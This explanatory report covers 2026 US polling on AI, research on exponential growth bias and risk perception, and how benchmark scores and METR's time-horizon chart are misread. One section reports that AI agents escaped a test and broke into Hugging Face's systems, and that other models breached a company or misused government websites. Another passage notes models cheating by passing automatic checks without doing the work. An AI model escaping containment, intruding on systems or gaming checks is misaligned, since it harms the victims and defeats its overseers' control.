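If people learned about AI's abilities mainly by using it, heavy users should see it differently from everyone else. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 US adults, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it between once and a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day.

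| Share of each group who | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 53% | 76% | 91% |
| expect a positive effect on the US over 10 years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| expect a negative effect on the US over 10 years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| expect a positive effect on education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| expect a negative effect on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
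| expect a negative effect on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are much more hopeful than non-users about education and about AI's overall effect on the country, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. A general liking or fear of AI doesn't easily explain this pattern. Using AI may help people see its benefits, while worries about jobs and privacy reach everyone through news and conversation. The survey can't show that using AI changed anyone's mind, since people who already like a technology are more likely to use it. It also had no questions about what AI can do, so we don't know whether heavy users have a more accurate picture.

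*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a small survey, found a similar divide between 48 software developers who used AI and nine who didn't. Both groups gave programming without AI an average rating of 3.76. The non-users, who were rating what they expected programming with AI to be like, gave it only 2.50, well below the rating users gave from experience. But even the users rated programming with AI lower than programming without it. Nine people are too few to say much about non-users in general.

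Results also depend on who counts as a heavy user and how pollsters phrase the question. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that two-thirds of the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day supported a local AI data center. In the Annenberg survey, about a third of adults counted as heavy users. Of these, 17% supported new data centers in their area and 60% opposed them.

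Most US workers still don't use AI in their jobs, where they might see it do difficult work. Pew found that 21% use it at work, up from 16% in 2024 (The Next Web, 2026).

### AI agents that broke into other systems

People could follow several AI incidents in 2026 without any expertise. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing that summer had got out of the test and broken into a different company's computers, and that at first neither company noticed. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hendrix also links to reports that a Meta model breached an outside company and that Anthropic's models misused government websites.

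Each of these is easy to tell as a story. A program escapes its confinement and breaks into someone else's property, and its maker has to admit it. Many people already know a similar story from films. Yam said that a notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked them to describe the risks of AI in their own words, and that she couldn't remember any feature film about a sinister smartphone.

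Incidents like these also fit debates that journalists and their readers were already having. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found three main debates, about how people build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. An agent that escapes a test bears directly on the last two. A higher score on a science benchmark is harder to connect to either, which may be one reason newspapers paid so little attention to o3. The study's data end before the 2026 incidents, so they don't show how newspapers covered them.

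Stories that are easy to follow can still leave people with a poor understanding. Someone who has read that an AI escaped from a test and hacked a company may not know what the test was for, how the AI got out or whether it could happen again. Their concern may be justified, but they couldn't explain how such an event would lead to harm.

### A famous problem in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 shows that a specialist advance can be easy to announce even when very few people can follow it. The problem was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, so a newspaper can convey the result's importance in one sentence. Claude Mythos Preview also made a small training program about 52 times faster, which is arguably more relevant to how quickly AI will improve. But hardly anyone outside the field had heard of that task, so most readers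 would need a paragraph of explanation to understand the number.

When AI solves a famous problem, readers learn that it did something the best mathematicians couldn't, but they don't learn whether it could do their accounts or run a laboratory. A reader who reasons in the way Vafa and his colleagues describe might assume that it can do both.

### Did the events of 2026 change people's minds?

The best way to look for a change in opinion is to compare answers to the same question over time. Four series of such answers cover parts of 2026.

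Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's March results, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports its September results. Reuters and Ipsos began asking their question in March. YouGov (2026) polls regularly for The Economist, and Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice.

| Pollster | Answer | Results |
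|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September |
| The Economist/YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% in early May 2026, 65% around June 1, 63% in late July, 71% in early October |
| Annenberg | AI will have a negative impact on the US over 10 years | 42% in February–March 2026, 39% in June–July |

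The Reuters/Ipsos result was a record for that poll and made the headline, but the 3-point rise could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4 points.

The apparent sharp rise in the Economist/YouGov series after the incidents, from 63% in July to 71% in October, compares Americans in general with registered voters. The series had already reached 71% in May. The three answers about pace in the May poll added up to 100%, so people apparently couldn't say they didn't know, which may have raised the figure. Three weeks later, when about one in eight people chose none of the three, YouGov found 65%. Offering a "not sure" option can make a large difference. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% weren't sure in a February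 survey.

In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, then barely moved. Even in September, after warnings about rogue AI agents, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

The Annenberg survey shows that opinion can change quickly when an issue affects people's own area. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and the increase was just as large among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Expectations of AI's effect on the country didn't change significantly over the same period. An improvement in a model's ability to do research isn't visible in the way a large building going up nearby would be.

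The intrusions may still have had an effect. Annenberg's second survey ended on July 19, more than a month before OpenAI published its official report on the Hugging Face breach. The Washington Post story that Hendrix links to, about Anthropic's models, is dated October 9, after all the polls had ended.

Even if opinion had jumped in September, the cause would have been hard to identify because so much happened that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, a researcher left Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival, AI produced the Navier–Stokes result, and candidates were arguing about data centers before the midterm elections. Reuters found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. This is good evidence that a story about AI can reach most of the public, but the question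 wasn't about the intrusions or the Navier–Stokes result. Researchers could measure the effect of one event by showing an account of it to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing the two halves' answers.

### Do governments need a warning shot?

Lovely described a common view in the AI world, held by both supporters and opponents of regulation, that the US federal government won't require safeguards until a major incident forces it to. People often call such an incident a "warning shot". It could be a disaster or a harmless but convincing demonstration of a dangerous capability.

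This is somewhat reasonable, because politicians have many problems competing for their time and a benchmark score gives them little reason to put AI first. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, they have a victim, a company to question and an event they can explain to voters. After the incidents of 2026, Amodei and other industry leaders called for a slower pace, and Hendrix cites a report that Democrats "seized on" the Trump administration's resistance to AI regulation in their midterm campaigns.

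But the administration's response suggests that an incident is not enough. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's call, saying he wanted to keep the US ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone can know all about the intrusions and still think that losing to China would be worse.

Lack of public support wasn't the obstacle either. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans already thought in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. By late September, Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

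The claim is also difficult to disprove. If Congress passes a strict law in 2027, people will say that the intrusions were the warning shot, and if it doesn't, they can say that the intrusions weren't serious enough. A fair test would have to specify in advance what kind of incident should lead to what kind of law, and how soon. Congress could not have settled the matter in a few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

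A warning about one danger may not help much with others, even if governments heed it. A break-in by an AI agent is a good reason to make companies contain their agents better, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot could help a novice in a wet lab. In Lovely's worst case, AI becomes powerful enough to escape human control permanently, either without any earlier incident or after incidents that people ignored.

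## Which habits of thought make fast growth and rare disasters hard to picture?

If AI could become dangerous without any earlier incident, people would have to judge the danger in advance, by extending a trend or by imagining something they have never seen. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people do both, and four of their findings could help explain why AI progress is hard to grasp. But the classic experiments were about things like air pollution, the letters in English words and nuclear power, so the findings apply to AI largely by analogy.

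### A task length that keeps doubling

Suppose an AI model can do software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. After t months, the length in hours is

3 × 2^(t/3.6)

It passes eight hours after about five months. After a year it reaches 30 hours, ten times where it started.

Someone who looks only at the last few months might draw a straight line instead. About 3.6 months ago, the length was 1.5 hours, so it has grown by about 25 minutes a month. At that rate, it would take a year to reach eight hours. The table compares the two methods and repeats the exercise for a length that doubles every seven months.

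| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Straight line from the 3.6-month trend | Doubling every 7 months | Straight line from the 7-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 8 hours | 5 months | 12 months | 10 months | 23 months |
| Length after one year | 30 hours | 8 hours | 9.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Length after two years | 305 hours | 13 hours | 32 hours | 8.1 hours |

The doubling time matters about as much as the shape of the curve. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the correct forecast for a year later is 30 hours. A person who draws a straight line expects 8 hours, and a person who understands exponential growth but thinks the doubling time is seven months expects 9.8.

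No trend is guaranteed to last. A virus spreads exponentially only until it starts to run out of people to infect. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months for another five years, AI could complete tasks that would take one person more than 150 years of full-time work, and it isn't clear what such a task would be. AI progress could slow down if companies run short of money or computing power, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

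### Exponential growth bias

The best-known experiment on exponential growth bias is Wagenaar and Sagaria's from 1975, described in Teichman and Zamir's *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022). Participants saw an index of air pollution for five consecutive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and had to guess its value five years later. The researchers put the right answer at 25,000. In some versions, 90% of people guessed less than half of that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth. Showing them a graph didn't help.

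People seemed to understand that the pollution index was multiplying, but they used far too small a multiplier. Wagenaar and Timmers described the typical guess with a formula in their 1978 paper *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If the true yearly multiplier is e^b, people use α·e^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. The index grew about 2.7-fold a year, so b is about 1. With β at 0.2, people would use a multiplier of 1.22 and expect the index to rise from 148 to only about 400 in five more years.

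Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They showed 128 psychology students the same kind of growth as three numbers (3, 20, 148), as five, or as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). The students who saw seven numbers guessed about a third as high as those who saw three. The researchers had expected this, because they thought people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. Similarly, someone who reads about every new AI model sees many small steps, and might underestimate progress more than someone who tries a chatbot once a year and sees one large step.

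Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed". According to Teichman and Zamir, he objected that the numbers did not quite follow an exponential curve and that air pollution need not grow exponentially. The second objection is more damaging because it means a low guess could have been a sensible forecast. A participant might have expected a government to act long before pollution rose more than a hundredfold. Any low forecast about AI could likewise be a sensible judgment rather than a failure to grasp exponential growth.

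Later experiments avoided this by telling people how fast the growth would be. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people, nearly all of them Swiss university students, to guess how many cases an imaginary country with 974 infections would have after 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). Half read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and half read that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. The right answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 for those given the percentage and 256,000 for those given the doubling time. Most participants knew about the bias, since more than 80% of each group thought the others would guess too low.

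People did much better when the growth was slower. When cases doubled every eight days, those who read the doubling time gave a median guess of 15,000, close to the correct answer of about 13,000. At that rate, cases double just under four times in thirty days, but they must double ten times to reach a million. In the AI example, the faster rate gives between three and four doublings in one year and ten in three years. Someone who knows the doubling time might therefore forecast next year quite well and still guess far too low for the year after.

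The bias also affected how people saw the real epidemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to guess the number of US cases on each of five recent days in March 2020. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses formed almost a straight line. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which suggests that difficulty with arithmetic was only part of the problem.

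In another of their experiments, participants learned that cases were doubling every three days. Some directly guessed the number of cases 15 days later, while others worked up to it in five three-day steps. The second group's guesses for day 15 were 173% higher, and they supported social distancing more strongly. Going step by step had made no difference in the 1975 experiment. It may have helped this time because each step was one doubling, so people only had to multiply by two. Lammers and his colleagues also thought people were more willing to learn about growth that threatened their own lives.

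Neither training nor effort reliably corrects exponential growth bias. Teichman and Zamir describe studies in which economics students showed the bias, though less than other students, and in which prizes for accuracy made people spend longer on their answers without improving them. In one study, about a third of the participants multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, ignoring compounding.

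### Does the bias explain forecasts about AI?

None of these experiments involved AI. The forecasting panel's predictions of METR's time horizon give some evidence about AI, but exponential growth bias can't fully explain them. The public's median date for the time horizon to reach eight hours was 2037, even though extending the public's own forecast for the end of 2026 in a straight line gives 2029. Many people probably had other reasons for giving a late date.

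A better test would tell people that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling at a stated rate, then ask what that length will be in three years. If their answers were still too low, the cause would be their arithmetic. If they did well but still gave a late date in their own forecasts, the cause would be doubt that the trend will last.

Benchmark scores are a poor example of exponential growth because they can't go above 100%. Once the top score on one version of SWE-bench had reached about 72%, it could not double again. Such scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat near the top. Forecasters who expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath in 2030 were badly wrong, but they weren't necessarily making the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria described.

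People can still misjudge something that grows quickly towards a limit. Teichman and Zamir describe an experiment in which small squares representing duckweed spread exponentially across a pond on a computer screen. Participants had to predict when the pond would be full, and because they underestimated the growth, their predictions were too late. The early saturation of so many benchmarks may seem similar, though nobody has as simple a rule for how benchmark scores rise.

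Task length and cost have no such limit. A task can take a person an hour, a month or a decade, and the cost of the same answer from a model can halve many times without reaching zero. The doubling example is therefore fair for task length, as long as researchers can find tasks long enough to measure it.

### Examples that come easily to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, found a similar error in a problem without a trend over time. They gave Israeli high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the numbers in the opposite order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students had done the first few multiplications and extrapolated, which gives a lower figure when the sequence starts with 1 × 2 × 3.

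Most of the paper is about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place.

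Another experiment used recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. People in a separate group wrote down the names they could remember, about 12 of the famous ones and eight of the others.

Judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because common things are easier to remember. It fails when something is memorable for another reason. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought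 that murder was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. Lichtenstein and her colleagues traced such errors to how often people hear about a cause of death and how easily they can remember or imagine it. Telling people to avoid the bias did not correct it.

The participants also tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. So people may overrate a rare danger if it makes a good story.

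Availability could explain why few people in the survey about the fictional chatbot Waso thought of deliberate misuse, though respondents found it easy to believe once they had read about it. But the survey wasn't designed to test availability, and the design of its scenarios could also explain the result.

The availability heuristic is harder to apply to a disaster that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman tested people's estimates of frequencies, so they could count the words or names and show that the estimates were wrong. They discussed one-off events separately. Nobody can use a count of past cases to check whether people underestimate the risk of AI helping to cause a pandemic.

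Events without a precedent can still come easily to mind if people have a vivid picture of them. In the 1970s, scientists at first won praise for holding back from some of their own experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Then speculation grew, and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, even though the dangers were hypothetical. The public may find an engineered pandemic easier to imagine than automated AI research for the same reason. Most people have lived through a pandemic and can picture a worse one, but few have seen the inside of an AI company.

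### Psychological distance

Trope and Liberman (2010) argued in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* that people think more abstractly about things that are further from their direct experience. An event can be distant because it is far in the future, happens in another place or to other people, or may never happen. Someone who is moving house next year might think of the move as a fresh start, but the day before, they are more likely to be thinking about boxes and whether the sofa will fit through the door.

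An AI-assisted pandemic can seem distant in all of these ways because it may be years away, may start in another country, and may never happen. A person might therefore think of it as "the risk from AI" and never ask whether the local hospital has enough masks. AI that speeds up AI research can seem distant in the same ways, and it happens inside a few companies that most people will never visit.

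But people can think about something abstractly and still care about it. Someone can care a great deal about future generations without picturing any particular person, and an abstract idea such as human extinction may worry people more than a detailed account of how a laboratory accident happens. The argument that distance lowers concern about AI depends on abstract thinking weakening concern, which would have to be tested in an experiment on AI risks.

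The theory is also a less secure basis for conclusions about AI than the work on exponential growth. Psychologists were still testing its basic claim in 2025, when *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues) reported four tests. Two repeated earlier experiments, one from 1998 on decisions about the near and distant future and one from 2006 on social events in near and distant places. The other two covered social distance and events that may not happen. People have these same kinds of distance in mind when they call AI risks remote, but ordinary decisions and social events are very different from engineered viruses.

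### Dread and unfamiliarity

Research on how people perceive risk suggests that some AI risks would worry them greatly. In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of two civic groups and experts on risk to rate 30 technologies and activities on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill many people at once. A later project collected more than 50,000 ratings and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which ones tended to go together.

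Slovic (1987) described two main dimensions of perceived risk in the journal *Science*. One is dread, which is high for risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for risks that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. In the study of 30 technologies, nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable characteristic. Experts and the other groups gave similar ratings, so people don't have to be ignorant about a technology to see it as dreadful or unfamiliar.

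An engineered pandemic would probably score very high on both dimensions. It could kill many people, nobody exposed to it would have chosen the risk, and a new virus might spread for some time before anyone noticed. It would also be hard to understand. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, that tends to make people more afraid of a risk, and they are more afraid still if it is invisible.

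It is harder to predict how people would rate automated AI research. It is unfamiliar, but a computer that improves another computer's code doesn't sound fatal. People are likely to dread it only if they connect it with AI escaping human control, which takes several steps of argument. Slovic and his colleagues collected the original ratings long before today's AI existed, so researchers would have to ask people to rate AI risks on the same scales.

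### Opposite predictions about engineered pandemics

Of the four findings, those on dread and unfamiliarity suggest that people would be more concerned about engineered pandemics, while those on distance and the lack of a precedent suggest that they would be less concerned. Someone could use the first pair to explain a poll that finds great concern and the second pair to explain one that finds little. Because the findings can be made to fit either result, we can't use them to learn why people answered as they did.

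One way to reconcile them is to separate what people think about unprompted from how they react when someone raises the subject. Slovic and his colleagues named each technology before asking for a rating. In everyday life, without such prompts, people are more likely to think about dangers that are recent, close or easy to remember. A person might rate an engineered pandemic as one of the worst things that could happen and then not think about it for a year.

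Polls about AI show a similar difference. Hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, but when a pollster asked about AI in 2026, most said it was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions' different dates and subjects explain some of the difference, and people can think AI is moving too fast without considering it the country's biggest problem. But the results are what one would expect if many people worry about AI mainly when someone brings it up.

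A person may be unconcerned about AI without being biased. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction mostly had different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology and saw extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI's abilities would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

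The podcast's guests also left about a third of their causal claims unstated, so listeners had to work out those steps themselves to picture how AI could lead to a disaster, or why it wouldn't. If they find the disaster hard to imagine, gaps in the explanation may be as much the cause as any habit of thought.

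## What do benchmark scores and the time-horizon chart measure, and how are they misread?

Most published numbers about AI are hard to interpret unless you know how researchers produced them. METR tried to offer something more intuitive with its time-horizon chart, which has become the best-known chart of AI progress but is easy to misread.

### What a score of 72% means

The top score of about 72% on one version of SWE-bench didn't mean that AI could fix 72% of a software company's bugs or was 72% of the way to replacing a programmer.

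The score depends on which bugs the designers chose. Suppose a model fixes 360 of 500 bugs, or 72%. If the designers drop 200 easy bugs that the model had fixed, its score falls to 160 out of 300, or 53%, even though the model hasn't changed.

A percentage point on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same change in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If 20 questions on a 100-question test depend on the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 20 points at once. A chart of the scores would show a sudden leap, though the model has learned only one new thing.

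The same gain in score can also matter more for some purposes than others. A company that wants AI to pay invoices unsupervised may find a model useless if it is right 90% of the time but very useful if it is right 99.9% of the time. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could be enough for a mathematician working on a famous unsolved problem.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the best score on each benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compared the gap with its standard error (SE), which measures how much the gap could vary by chance:

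R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

S is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and near 0 when there is a clear gap between them. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 88%. The standard error is about 10 points, so R is 0.2 and S is 0.96, which the researchers class as very high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 70% instead, S would be 0.07.

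A study of 60 benchmarks found that 29 were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Benchmarks put together by experts took longer to saturate. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help, but only four benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to be sure.

The figure of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and her colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. With all 400, S in the first example would be 0.44 instead of 0.96. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. We can therefore be more confident in the ranking than in the number of saturated benchmarks.

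A high S doesn't mean that AI has mastered the subject either. If the top five models all scored 30%, S would be 1. When the top scores on a chart stop rising, the test may have become too easy, or every company may be stuck on the same problem.

### Which results companies publicise

Most people hear about a new model's scores from the company that made it, and the company decides which ones to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs the 231 benchmarks that 11 major AI developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

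This makes it hard to compare two companies' models, or even one company's model with its predecessor. Companies also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks serve companies' marketing more than science.

The counts don't prove that companies were hiding bad results, since a developer may drop a benchmark because it is saturated or add one because its model can do something new. But readers can't tell from an announcement whether the company ran 10 tests and published them all or ran 40 and published the best 10.

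A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score. This makes results harder to cherry-pick, but an outsider has even less idea what one extra point means.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's solution was to use hours, a unit everybody knows. Its time-horizon chart has since spread far beyond specialists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who described the chart as the first argument many people encounter that AI will matter a great deal. The chart also informed the forecasts in *AI 2027*, which reached millions of people, including the US vice president, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*.

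To make the chart, METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original version, these ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed.

METR then gives the AI model each task six times and records how often it succeeds. Its staff look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by passing the automatic check without doing the work.

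Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. It has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose METR tested an imaginary model on 10 tasks of each of four lengths, with six attempts at each task:

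| Time a person needs | Successes out of 60 attempts | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56 | 93% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 49 | 82% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 29 | 48% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 13 | 22% | 20% |

A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results well. It crosses 50% at four hours and 80% at one hour, and these times are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons. METR repeats this for each model and plots the horizons against the models' release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

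### What the hours do not mean

MIT Technology Review has called the time-horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph" in AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) praised the magazine's explanation of it. In a January post for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, listed the misreadings he sees most often.

The hours in a model's time horizon are the time a person would need to do the tasks. One misreading is that a model with a 16-hour time horizon can work alone for 16 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model with a ten-minute time horizon could also run for three days without producing anything useful.

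Another misreading is to treat the horizon as a measure of how many jobs AI can do. But the horizon is very different outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. According to Kwa, the time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to look at a screen and operate the computer, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on it. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on such work. Kwa put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

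Even within programming, doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily halve the work left for people. The model may need help half as often, but Kwa expects the remaining failures to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Longer tasks also aren't always harder for AI. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no relationship between the models' success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and Kwa says he doesn't know why.

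People also overestimate how reliable a model is on tasks within its time horizon. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. A headline could describe the same model as doing two days' work or a morning's work, depending on which success rate it used. On a curve through these two points, the model would fail about one in 11 tasks that take a person an hour. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

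A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, where trying again wouldn't help, and had mixed results on the rest.

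News stories also sometimes present an increase in task length as an equal increase in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. The length of the tasks had doubled, but nobody has shown that a two-hour task takes twice as much ability as a one-hour task, so Lewis's objection still partly applies to the chart.

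### How precise the estimates are

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time-horizon estimate, and the intervals for recent models are very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and warns against taking the central estimate literally.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
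| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

All three intervals include 10 hours, but the order of the models is more certain than this overlap suggests, because the models attempted the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors. If METR's long tasks happen to be unusually easy, for example, every model's time horizon will be too high. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

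The intervals are so wide because METR had few long tasks, and for many of those it had only an expert's guess at how long a person would take. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do.

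Another weakness of the 80% time horizon is that METR doesn't measure it separately, but reads it off the same curve as the 50% horizon. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. A reader who commented on *How to game the METR plot* fitted a more flexible curve and left out METR's shortest tasks. That curve levelled off at about 70% success, even for very short tasks, so it had no 80% horizon. The check was informal, but it shows how much the 80% horizon can depend on which short tasks METR includes and what shape of curve it assumes.

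The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning tasks and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. That analysis uses human times predicted by a language model rather than measured. But its doubling time of 4.8 months is fairly close to the recent figures on METR's chart.

The growth rate is more robust than any single time-horizon estimate. If all of METR's estimates were twice as high as they should be, the doubling time would be the same. The tasks in the original paper also differed in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error of 25% or even 100% in estimating how long they take humans makes little difference to the long-run trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse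 its old estimates for the earliest models.

Errors matter more when judging whether progress has recently sped up. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that METR never measured how long people take on most of the longer tasks. If the guesses for those tasks are too high, newer models will seem to have improved faster than they did.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart on November 20, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she thought there was only about a one in five chance of more than 40.

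The same month, Kwa still stood by an extrapolation in which AI reaches a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even if it doubled only every seven months.

The meaning of a month-long time horizon is less clear. People doing a month-long project usually talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but METR's original tasks involved no conversation. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the usual supervision.

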